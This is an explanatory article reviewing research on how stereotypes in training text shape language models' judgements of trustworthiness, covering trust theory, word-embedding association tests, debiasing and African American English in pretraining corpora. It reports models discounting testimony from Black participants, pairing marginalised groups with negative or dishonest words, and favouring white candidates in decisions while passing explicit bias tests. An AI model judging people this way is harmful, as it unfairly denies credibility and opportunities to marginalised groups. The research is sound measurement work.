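# How stereotypes in training data affect language models' judgments of who is trustworthy

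## Trustworthiness, stereotypes and how models learn from text

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large body of human writing, which contains stereotypes. A stereotype is a trait that people associate with a social group and apply to its members without evidence about them as individuals. Many stereotypes concern honesty and reliability. People increasingly use language models for tasks that involve judging people, such as screening job applicants, so researchers have begun to study how the models treat marginalised groups, which have less power or standing in a society, such as racial minorities or disabled people. A model might rate members of these groups as less trustworthy, treat their statements as less credible, or give them less when a decision depends on trust.

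*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to solve a small guessing problem, and another participant reported the colour of a chip to it as evidence. The prompts differed only in how they described the participant. The model treated the report as worthless in 13% of sessions when the prompt did not describe the participant, 17% when it described a white elementary-school boy, and 77% when it described a Black elementary-school boy.

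The word "trust" covers several different things, so "the model trusts Black children less" is too simple a summary.

### Trust, trustworthiness and acting on trust

Many later researchers build on an account of trust from the study of workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. This willingness to be vulnerable distinguishes trust from prediction. For example, if a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment but don't trust the boss with bad news.

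Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make it reasonable to rely on a person. Mayer and colleagues reduce a long list of proposed qualities to three: ability, benevolence and integrity.

- Competence (they call it ability) is skill in a particular domain. An employee may be excellent at technical analysis and a poor choice for the first call to an important customer.
- Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, apart from any profit in it. Their example is a mentor who helps a junior colleague without any duty or reward.
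- Integrity is keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Someone who consistently follows the principle of profit at any cost has principles, but most people would not credit them with integrity.

The three can vary separately. A highly skilled mentor with a spotless reputation may not care about the junior colleague, who would then be unwise to confess a mistake. A kind mentor who doesn't understand the company could do real damage. People can similarly stereotype a group as capable but lacking good intentions, or the reverse, which is why many psychologists sort stereotypes by warmth (perceived good intentions) and competence (perceived ability). Whether to trust someone therefore depends on what they are being trusted to do.

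Mayer and colleagues also separate trust from the action that follows it. In their model, a person weighs trust against the risk of the situation and acts only if the trust is greater. A small loan therefore does not by itself show that the lender has a low opinion of the borrower, since the lender may simply be worried about the economy.

A language model has nothing to lose, so it cannot be vulnerable in the sense this definition requires. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) therefore use the term "emulated" trust, which they infer from a model's output. For example, if a bank asks a model how much to lend an applicant, the amount the model suggests implies some level of trust, even though the bank didn't ask for a trust score.

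A model can express trust in three distinct ways. It can rate a person's character, for instance by scoring their honesty; make or recommend a decision that depends on trust, such as lending or hiring; or give more or less weight to something the person reports. These outputs can favour different groups even within a single experiment, so ratings alone can be misleading. The model in which Arnold and colleagues found the widest racial gap discarded 46% of reports from participants described as Black and 9% from those described as white. Yet when it did rate their reliability, it scored the Black participants slightly higher, at 0.85 against 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1.

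### Harms of depiction and harms of allocation

Ratings and decisions also tend to do different kinds of harm. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) traces the usual distinction between allocational and representational harm to a 2017 paper by Solon Barocas and colleagues. Allocational harm occurs when members of a group unfairly lose access to opportunities or resources such as jobs, loans or housing. Representational harm lies in how a system depicts a group and what people come to believe about the group as a result. For example, an image search for "doctor" that returns mostly men affects who people think looks like a doctor, even though it denies nobody a job. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) adds that representational harms often contribute to allocational ones, because a stereotype can serve to justify unequal treatment, and that they can do damage even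 when no decision follows.

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, argue that researchers often use "harm" to mean both what a system does and what happens in the world as a result. If a system produces a sentence that stereotypes a group, the sentence is the system's behaviour, and any strengthening of a social hierarchy that results is the impact. Most experiments on trust and language models measure behaviour in an artificial setting, so showing an impact on real people requires separate evidence.

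That step can fail even when the measurement is good. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested ten models on two tasks in which only some candidates could receive a limited resource. Common bias measures, which compare groups' average scores or the overall spread of scores, did not reliably predict which groups lost out. Suppose a model scores a hundred applicants, the employer interviews the top five, and two groups have the same average score. If one group's scores bunch in the middle while the other's run from very low to very high, all five interviews may go to the second group, even though a comparison of averages would show no bias.

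### Being believed

The third output, belief in what a person reports, has its own literature in philosophy. In *Testimonial Injustice*, Miranda Fricker (2007) starts from a listener's duty to match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. A speaker who is given less credibility than the evidence supports has a credibility deficit. In Fricker's central case, testimonial injustice is a credibility deficit caused by identity prejudice, which is prejudice about the speaker's race, gender, class or other social identity.

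Fricker's main example is the trial of Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The evidence suggests that the attacker led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. The all-white jury convicts him anyway because the jurors cannot accept a Black man's word over a white woman's. Fricker thinks the jurors are sincere but that prejudice has distorted their judgement. She also calls the injustice systematic because the same prejudice affects every other part of Robinson's life.

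Fricker reserves the term "testimonial injustice" for credibility deficits that involve something ethically bad in the listener's judgement. She gives the example of a philosopher who discounts a new acquaintance's opinions on ethics because he is listed under medical sciences, when he is actually a medical ethicist. The philosopher has underrated him, but through an honest mistake, so Fricker does not count this as testimonial injustice.

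That condition makes the concept awkward to apply to a program. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) still apply it in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*. They argue that models learn from prejudiced text, reproduce the prejudice at enormous scale, and so undermine the credibility of marginalised groups. Arnold and colleagues are more guarded about the discarded reports in their own experiment, which they attribute to training meant to stop models from using race in their judgements. On their account, the deficit comes from a correction for prejudice rather than from prejudice itself.

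Fricker's text gives some support to both sides. Her requirement of a fault in the listener seems to rule out software. But she also holds that social power can operate with no particular person exercising it, and that shared images of a group can shape a conversation even when neither party believes them. This describes a stereotype in a training corpus fairly well. An experiment can measure a credibility deficit and show that it follows a group label, but it cannot settle this disagreement or determine who, if anyone, is at fault. The fault may well lie with the people who built or deployed the system.

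### How associations get from text into a model

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text from the pretraining corpus and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The training program checks which word did come next and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model would have given that word a higher probability, repeating this across the whole corpus. Training reduces the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. For any context, that average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word follows that context in the corpus.

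Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus contains 1,000 sentences that begin by mentioning a shopkeeper from group A and 1,000 that begin by mentioning one from group B. The shopkeeper is called dishonest in 200 of the group A sentences and 50 of the group B sentences. A model that predicts this corpus as well as possible gives "dishonest" a probability of 0.20 after the group A opening and 0.05 after the group B opening. The model has learned how often people write that these shopkeepers are dishonest, and nothing in the training procedure tests whether those from group A cheat more often.

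A model represents words as lists of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar lists. An association learned from sentences about shopkeepers can therefore carry over to tenants or witnesses, or from the name of a group to first names common in it. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) describes how researchers measure these associations, either by comparing the lists of numbers or by looking at the model's probabilities.

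One way a corpus can be skewed against a group is by containing a lot of hostile text about it. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) look for such text in Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages often used for pretraining. Their software finds mentions of demographic groups and classifies how positively or negatively the text speaks of each one.

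The corpus may also contain too little text by the group, a problem that counting hostile sentences would not reveal. Kay and colleagues point out that models tend to reproduce the voices that dominate online and leave out others. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which communities with many speakers and strong oral traditions are missing from the data because nobody has digitised their language. A model then learns about such a group mostly from outsiders, and the group's own way of writing remains rare and unfamiliar.

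Developers usually filter web text before training on it, removing duplicates, unwanted languages and pages that a classifier marks as toxic. According to *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026), toxicity filters may remove a disproportionate amount of text in dialect. A filter meant to remove hostile writing about a group can therefore also remove writing by its members.

After pretraining, models go through further stages, often called post-training or alignment. In human feedback training, people compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model towards the kind they prefer. This discourages openly bigoted answers, but the underlying association may survive. Lin and Li give the example of a model that rejects the idea that men make better leaders but still favours male candidates for a leadership post.

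Researchers disagree about how much the later stages change. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B with the same pretraining data, one before alignment and one after. They first asked each version whether it agreed with statements linking "black" to negative words, guilt and weapons. Alignment cut the share of biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1%. They then had each version pair the words "black" and "white" with good and bad items. An unbiased model should give about 50% biased answers on this task, but alignment raised the share from 64.1% to 91.4%.

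When Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's score was only 38.5%. Their explanation is that the aligned model processes "black" in the pairing task as a colour, so the safeguards it learned for race are not triggered. If so, some of the earlier 91.4% may reflect the old habit of using "dark" to mean "bad" rather than a view of Black people. The comparison still shows that later training can change a model's answers a great deal while the pretraining data stay the same.

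Other studies found less change. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which also used Llama models, found that alignment reduced openly stated stereotypes but left indirect ones roughly unchanged. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints, copies of models saved at successive points in training, across 25 mixtures of pretraining data. Bias appeared very early in pretraining, and its overall level then held steady, with only some types shifting slightly. Evidence this broad makes pretraining the more likely source of most stereotyped associations. Later training seems to have more influence over when models express them.

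### Changing one cue

Nearly all the experiments on trust share one design. The researcher writes a case, such as a loan application, and makes copies that differ only in a cue to group membership, which may be a word for a race, a first name or a dialect. The model judges each copy many times, and the researcher subtracts the average result for one cue from the average for the other. Because the copies are otherwise identical, a gap larger than chance has to come from the model's response to the cue. In real lending records, it is hard to say which difference mattered, because groups also differ in income, savings and much else. Lerman and Dover extend the design by also switching the person's competence, benevolence and integrity between high and low, which lets them compare the effect of age, gender or religion with the effect of conduct.

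Using first names as the cue is a weak point in the design because a name can suggest social class or age as well as race, and a model may be reacting to those.

A clean result shows that the model treats the two groups differently, but not why. The cause could be hostile text in the corpus, missing text, a filter, human feedback training, the wording of the prompt, or some combination. Similar stereotypes in the training data and the output suggest that the data contributed, but this is only a correlation.

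The direct test of whether training data causes a bias is to change the data, retrain the model and see whether the bias changes. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a general method for such experiments and observes that few studies have linked bias to data in this way. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports one such experiment, using models small enough to retrain with little compute. For every sentence with a gendered word, the researchers added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the corpus about 59% larger and balanced it between men and women. Gender bias grew steadily during training on the original corpus but not on the balanced one. Adding the same number of randomly duplicated sentences instead reduced bias only a little, so the extra text alone was not responsible. The result held when they repeated the balanced training from different random starting points.

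This is good evidence that data can cause bias, though it concerns gender in very small models and not judgements of honesty in large ones. The experiment is hard to scale up because retraining a large model for every change to its corpus costs too much. A cheaper approach is to compare existing models whose training differs in known ways. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) does this for reasoning errors, such as overvaluing certain outcomes, and concludes that they originate in pretraining. The method requires full access to the pretrained models and to the data from later training, so the researchers used two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Outsiders don't have this access to the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models used in much of the research on trust, so they can change the cue in the prompt but not the text the model learned from.

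## Association tests: from word vectors to chat models

The first evidence that models learn stereotypes from text came from word embeddings, which are small enough for outside researchers to inspect and even retrain. A word embedding gives each word one fixed list of numbers, called a vector. Word embeddings are a simpler predecessor of the representations in chat models, which compute a new vector for a word each time it appears, depending on the sentence.

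Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined an embedding trained on Google News that represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". The same steps applied to "computer programmer" lead to "homemaker". Bolukbasi and colleagues also ranked occupations along the direction from "he" to "she", and found nurse, receptionist and homemaker at the female end and captain, architect and boss at the male end.

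Counting word pairs would not give this result. The phrase "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", presumably because writers leave out what readers already assume, yet the vector for "nurse" is closer to the female words. Embeddings also link words that appear near the same other words, so a group's name could end up close to "dishonest" even if few sentences call its members dishonest.

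### The Word Embedding Association Test

Researchers usually measure how close two vectors are by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding numbers, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

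*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), published in *Science* in 2017, introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures stereotypes in word vectors. It is modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into categories. If someone sorts faster when flowers and pleasant words share a key than when insects and pleasant words do, psychologists infer that the person associates flowers with pleasantness. WEAT replaces the reaction times with cosines between word vectors.

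The test needs four lists of words. Two target sets of equal size, *X* and *Y*, stand for the groups, for example through typical first names. Two attribute sets, *A* and *B*, hold contrasting words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. Each target word *w* gets an association score:

*s*(*w*) = (mean cosine of *w* with the words in *A*) − (mean cosine of *w* with the words in *B*)

The effect size is the gap between the two groups' average scores, divided by how much the scores vary overall:

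effect size = (mean of *s* over *X* − mean of *s* over *Y*) / (standard deviation of *s* over *X* and *Y* together)

It can range from −2 to 2. A small example has two invented groups with two names each, and vectors of only two numbers. *A* contains only "honest", with the vector (1, 0), and *B* contains only "dishonest", with the vector (0, 1).

| Name | Group | Vector | Cosine with "honest" | Cosine with "dishonest" | Score |
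|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn | *X* | (24, 7) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Tolo | *X* | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Vesh | *Y* | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Vumi | *Y* | (7, 24) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The groups average 0.44 and −0.44, a gap of 0.88. The standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.50, so the effect size is about 1.76, close to the maximum.

A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the gap. It divides the same target words into two equal groups in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large. Four names can be divided in six ways, and only the original grouping gives a gap as large as 0.88. The *p*-value is therefore 1/6, which is weak evidence despite the large effect size. Real tests use longer lists for this reason.

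Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on the GloVe embedding, trained on about 840 billion words of web text. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, with an effect size of 1.41 and a *p*-value below 10⁻⁸. Two further tests used names from a hiring experiment with fictitious applicants and gave effect sizes of 1.50 and 1.28. The researchers also found large, significant effects when they repeated their tests on the Google News embedding. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports the same racial difference with much longer lists of positive and negative words.

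### Pleasantness and character

The racial result concerns pleasantness. The pleasant list includes "honest", "loyal" and "honor", and the unpleasant list includes "jail" and "murder", but the score averages over each whole list, so a large effect could come mostly from words that have nothing to do with character. A pleasantness association also doesn't reliably predict behavior, even in people. Caliskan and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants' scores on the Implicit Association Test did not predict how well they cooperated.

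Researchers have studied honesty in word embeddings less than gender and careers. One widely used word list for religion comes closer to honesty, pairing Jews with "greedy" and Muslims with "violent" and "terrorist", words that bear on benevolence and integrity. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, reanalysed this list in several embeddings, adding neutral words and ordinary descriptions of people as controls. The vector for "muslim" tended to be closest to the stereotypes about Muslims, but stereotypes about the other religions came next, ahead of the control words, so part of the closeness may come from religious or negative vocabulary in general. "Priest" was closest to the ordinary descriptions. Across the religion, gender and race lists, they found mostly small differences with wide uncertainty, and concluded that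 lists this short usually give no strong reason to claim systematic bias.

So embeddings provide good evidence that African American names have less pleasant associations in web text, and much thinner evidence about honesty.

### Removing documents from the corpus

The name result is still a correlation between a corpus and a pattern in the vectors. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, tested the cause directly by changing the corpus. They defined a document's contribution to bias as

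*B*(*w*) − *B*(*w̃*)

where *B* is the WEAT effect size, *w* is the embedding trained on the full corpus and *w̃* is the embedding trained without that document.

Retraining once for every document would take far too long, so they estimated the contributions. Their method subtracts a document's word counts from the corpus totals, then uses the slope and curvature of the training objective to calculate how far the vectors in the test would move. To check the estimates, they removed sets of documents, retrained the embedding several times from different random starting points and measured the bias again. The estimates and the measured changes agreed almost perfectly (*r*² of at least 0.985).

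In 20 years of *New York Times* articles, the association of men with science and women with the arts had an effect size of 1.14. The association reversed after removal of the 1,000 articles that the method identified as adding most to the bias, which made up only 0.07% of the corpus. Across all experiments, removing targeted sets of articles changed the bias significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 36 for random sets.

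The effect also carried over to word2vec, another kind of embedding. Removing the 10,000 articles that most affected GloVe's bias, under 1% of the corpus, lowered word2vec's bias from 1.35 to 0.11. The new embedding solved analogies about as well as the old one.

Most of the influential articles had effects that made sense. An article listing new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all of them men, strengthened the stereotype, and an article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy weakened it. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms, which fits the idea that associations spread through shared neighbouring words.

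This is among the clearest causal evidence in the field, though it concerns gender and science rather than race and honesty. Brunet and colleagues found that removing articles moved the vectors for rare test words, such as "hers" and the astronomy terms, much more than those for common ones. A few articles can therefore shift a rare word enough to change the average, so the 0.07% figure doesn't mean that the other 99.93% of the newspaper was free of the stereotype.

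### The objection that embeddings only mirror reality

Some people reply that an embedding just reflects what the world is like, and for occupations they are partly right. Caliskan and colleagues compared the gender associations of 50 occupation words with the percentage of women in each job in the United States in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.90. "Nurse" is close to the female words at least partly because most nurses are women. For first names used by both men and women, the correlation with census data was 0.84.

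Even for occupations, though, text does not reflect the world accurately. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak point out that people write about heads more often than kidneys, although kidneys are no rarer. They also cite earlier work in which the difference between men's and women's jobs was much larger in a corpus than in reality.

The reply is much weaker for character traits. Researchers can compare the vector for "nurse" with labour statistics, but they have no statistics on honesty to compare with the vector for a first name. Pleasantness isn't a fact about a group at all. Caliskan and colleagues mention that Koreans and Japanese people living in their own countries each associate the other nation with less pleasant words. These opposite associations can't both describe the same fact. They reflect who is making them, and a corpus written mostly by one group would presumably reflect that group's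 view. The *New York Times* experiment also suggests that associations depend on the corpus, since deleting 1,000 articles reversed one while the number of women working in science stayed the same.

Crime is a harder case because official figures exist. But arrest and conviction rates depend partly on whom the police stop and whom the courts convict, and journalists then choose which cases to write about. A model trained on the resulting text reflects all of these influences. Even an accurate average for a group would be poor evidence about whether a particular applicant or witness is honest.

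The objection holds only to the extent that an embedding may be a fair record of what people write. Such a record is useful to a historian of prejudice but is a bad basis for deciding whom to believe.

### How stable the scores are

The effect size is easy to misread because it measures how cleanly two groups separate, regardless of how large the gap between them is. In the worked example, dividing all four scores by ten would shrink the gap from 0.88 to 0.088 but leave the effect size at 1.76.

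Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak illustrate the problem with cosines drawn at random, so that no bias exists. They deliberately picked an unusual sample with an effect size of 1.27. In the individual cosines, the difference between the groups was between 0.005 and 0.061 on one attribute set and not significant on the other. They also report that about 38% of 10,000 simulated samples had an effect size at least that extreme. That share looks too high, because with their 16 independent random scores, it should be only about 1%. Either way, their point that small gaps can produce large effect sizes holds.

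Choices that have nothing to do with the corpus also affect the scores. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, studied the measure that Bolukbasi and colleagues used, which averages how far neutral words lean towards one gender. The score fell steadily as the vectors got longer, and it often varied more with vector length than with the choice of corpus. In some cases, whether Twitter or Wikipedia looked more biased depended on vector length. The ranking of individual professions was fairly stable once vectors had at least 128 numbers.

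*Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that WEAT mixes openly stated prejudice with the implicit bias it is supposed to measure, because a corpus contains both.

A researcher who chooses the word lists could also unintentionally pick ones that confirm a hunch. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) describes a method that avoids this by generating the tests automatically. In three public embeddings, the biases it found largely matched stereotypes that crowd workers recognised. The evidence that stereotyped associations exist is therefore stronger than the evidence for any single number for their strength, and comparisons between corpora are reliable only when the training settings are the same.

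### Removing associations or hiding them

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried to remove gender bias from the embedding. They identified the direction in which pairs such as "she" and "he" differ, and set every gender-neutral word's position along it to zero. They then made each neutral word equally close to both members of such pairs. "Nurse" was then no nearer to "she" than to "he", while "queen" stayed female because it is female by definition.

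Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that most of the gender stereotype remained in word vectors after the repair. "Nurse" was no longer biased towards "she", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender bias and used a program to sort them into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original male or female bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the repair. A classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy. With a second repair method, which built the correction into training, the classifier's accuracy was nearly 97%.

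This matters in practice because a system that screens applicants can usually favour men without relying on the word "she", by learning to favour a cluster of words that men use more. Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed such indirect bias, such as the link between "receptionist" and "softball", but Gonen and Goldberg showed how much of it remained after debiasing.

Caliskan and colleagues were sceptical of debiasing for a different reason. The association between an occupation and a gender is harmful when a program is used to judge job applicants but useful when it is used to study old job adverts, so they wanted systems to keep the information and learn when not to act on it. Human feedback training roughly attempts this, and it too can leave the underlying association in place.

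### Chat models that pass explicit tests

Outsiders usually can't see the internal vectors of commercial chat models, so Bai, Wang and colleagues designed tests that need only a model's answers (*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, 2025). They first confirmed that OpenAI's GPT-4 looked unbiased on standard tests. For example, when a question about two people from different groups gave too little information to answer, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

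In their word association test, a model gets a shuffled list of words and two group labels, and must write one of the labels after each word. The bias score is the share of words paired with "black" that are negative, plus the share of words paired with "white" that are positive, minus 1. If six of the eight words a model pairs with "black" are negative and six of the eight it pairs with "white" are positive, the score is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. An even split gives 0, and a completely stereotypical pairing gives 1. In one example, GPT-4 paired all eight positive words with "white" and all eight negative words with "black".

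Bai and colleagues tested eight models: two from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and four based on Meta's Llama. They used 33,600 different prompts to cover 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found bias on 19 of them. For sexual orientation, the bias favoured gay people. The results were strongest for race, where models linked "black" to negative words, weapons and guilt, which is the closest of the three to integrity. Larger models tended to show more bias than smaller ones.

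Part of the racial result may come from the colour words themselves, as Sun and colleagues suggested for Llama 3. Consistent with this, African and Arab names drew less negativity than the word "black" did, and Asian and Hispanic names drew none. But the bias against African names suggests that colour words don't explain the whole result.

A second set of prompts asked the models for decisions instead of word associations. For example, a model wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. GPT-4 more often recommended the white candidate as the executive. Across models and stereotypes, the decisions disadvantaged marginalised groups significantly more than half the time, though this bias was weaker than the bias in word associations. The models refused to answer in about 20% of the decision tests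 but never refused the word lists.

Both tests force a choice between two groups, so a slight preference can produce a complete split if the model gives the same answer every time. A score near 1 therefore shows how consistent a preference is more than how strong it is. To examine this, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 answer yes or no about one person at a time. The bias shrank but did not disappear. On a scale where 1 means always saying yes, GPT-4 scored 0.85 for putting members of marginalised groups in an unfavourable role and 0.59 for putting other people in one. For favourable roles the scores were close, at 0.97 and 0.93.

 

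Bai and colleagues also found that word associations predicted decisions. For each one-point rise in GPT-4's association score, the odds of a decision against the marginalised group were about 2.7 times as high. But they put both tasks in the same prompt and matched their content, so the model may partly have been staying consistent with what it had just written. They compared the association scores with WEAT scores from separate OpenAI embeddings. The correlation was 0.36 across single prompts and 0.72 across whole stereotypes, which suggests that the old and new tests measure related patterns.

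Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word association test on newer models, using 15 of the stereotypes. They ran each model family with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These are the average bias scores:

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
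|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 without, o3 with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The original finding held in all four model families when the models answered without reasoning. Reasoning sharply reduced the bias in two of the families, although the OpenAI comparison involves two different models. The link between race and guilt weakened most, while the link between skin tone and negative words hardly changed, perhaps because "dark" and "light" have many other uses.

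Apsel and Jones then tried words such as "cause" and "restore", which are neutral in themselves but usually appear near negative or positive words. Reasoning did not weaken those associations. One explanation they offer is that reasoning brings in values from later training, which cover stereotypes but not words like "cause". If so, the associations from the corpus may remain in the model, much as they did in the debiased embeddings.

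The most direct test of trustworthiness is in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues, 2026). Seven models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta were given the same kind of task in English and Spanish, with "transgender" and "cisgender" as the labels. One of the eight categories was veracity, which contrasted words such as "trustworthy", "honesty" and "credibility" with "deceit", "fraud" and "unreliable". Veracity was among the categories that showed consistent bias against transgender people. When asked directly, however, every model rejected assigning good traits to one group and bad traits to the other.

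The veracity list also contains "real", "fake", "authentic" and "counterfeit". A model could associate these words with "transgender" because of hostile writing about whether transgender people's gender is genuine. That is a different prejudice from expecting them to lie or break promises, and scoring the honesty words alone would distinguish the two prejudices.

Hirsch and colleagues also had the models choose which of two patients should get a medical appointment. Most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology, while the OpenAI and Google models favoured transgender patients for HIV testing and mental health care. The bias followed the stereotype attached to each service, and none of the choices depended on whether the patient was honest.

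## Training corpora: how African American English is represented

Association tests show what a model has learned from text about a group. Training data can also contain too little text by the group. One detailed study of this problem concerns African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many, but not all, Black Americans use. In AAE, "he be driving" means that he drives regularly, and "he at home" omits a verb that mainstream English requires. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open pretraining corpora for AAE, asked native speakers about the results, and tested how developers' filters would treat AAE.

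### How much AAE the corpora contain

Web pages carry no label for dialect, so Deas and colleagues used a classifier that other researchers had built from tweets. It estimates from a document's words how probable each of several varieties of English is, and they counted a document as AAE if that was the most probable one. They searched eight corpora in full and took a 250-gigabyte sample of each of the four largest. These are some of the results:

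| Corpus | A model trained on it | Documents classified as AAE |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | none listed | 0.18% |
| Dolma | OLMo | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon | 0.12% |
| C4 | T5 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb (sample) | none listed | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | OpenLLaMA | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | none listed | 0.0009% |

The share of documents in African American English (AAE) roughly falls as developers filter more strictly. RedPajama-v2 is lightly filtered, while FineWeb-Edu keeps only text that looks educational, and about one in 110,000 of its documents is in AAE. The RedPajama-v2 figure is the least certain. Its margin of error is 0.09 percentage points, and the document counts printed beside it give 0.39% instead, a discrepancy with no obvious explanation.

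Deas and colleagues call AAE underrepresented compared with US demographics. They are surely right, but population only roughly predicts how much text a language or dialect has online. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* notes that Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but hardly any presence online, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a large presence. People who speak AAE at home may also write mainstream English on a website. Some of the shortfall therefore probably predates any decision by a developer.

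The classifier's frequent errors are a bigger problem. Three native AAE speakers with a background in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 texts it had labeled as AAE and found AAE features in fewer than half. The classifier was also less accurate when its confidence was high. The annotators found AAE features in 44.7% of the texts to which it gave a probability of AAE between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne.

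Weighting each probability band by its size gives an overall rate of about 42%. If that rate held for every flagged document, AAE would make up about 0.03% of C4 instead of 0.07%. But the annotators checked only texts with a probability of at least 0.5, and most of the 280,604 flagged documents fall below that. The classifier can also miss AAE, for instance when a long page in mainstream English quotes a few lines of it. So the shares show that AAE is rare, but they are too rough for much further calculation.

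### Lyrics, adverts and imitation

The AAE that does get in is an odd selection that appears to include hip hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues compared the flagged documents with a large collection of these lyrics, counting a match when a document shared eight consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) with a song. About 12% of the flagged documents in C4 matched, and nearly 15% did in a version of C4 built without its banned-word filter. They consider this a low estimate because their collection lacks many songs and spelling differences can hide a match. But eight tokens is short enough for an ordinary phrase to match by accident.

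Lyrics are real African American English and an important part of Black culture. But pretraining data doesn't label songs as songs, so nothing distinguishes a line performed in character from something the writer would say to a colleague.

The annotators also thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they saw AAE features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Of these, 70% did not seem to be written by a human. The rest included companies' social media posts, one of which told readers to "ball out" by clicking a link, and forum posts that used AAE features excessively. Some of the flagged texts were in other varieties, such as Hawaiian Creole.

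Some of the 51% is probably genuine text, because native speakers sometimes doubt genuine text. Deas and colleagues give a rough comparison from their earlier work, in which annotators judged 21% of AAE texts by human writers to be unnatural or not human-written. But 51% is much higher, and the annotators agreed with one another fairly well on this question.

They did not agree about stereotypes. The study reports that 24.5% of the AAE texts in C4 reinforce stereotypes of AAE or its speakers, and that 28.9% would be inappropriate for a model to produce. The usual measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

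κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often the annotators agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance, so a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. After Deas and colleagues converted the ratings to yes or no, kappa was 0.747 for whether a text had AAE features, 0.619 for whether a native speaker wrote it, and −0.021 for whether it reinforced a stereotype. The last figure is based on only about 14 shared texts per pair of annotators.

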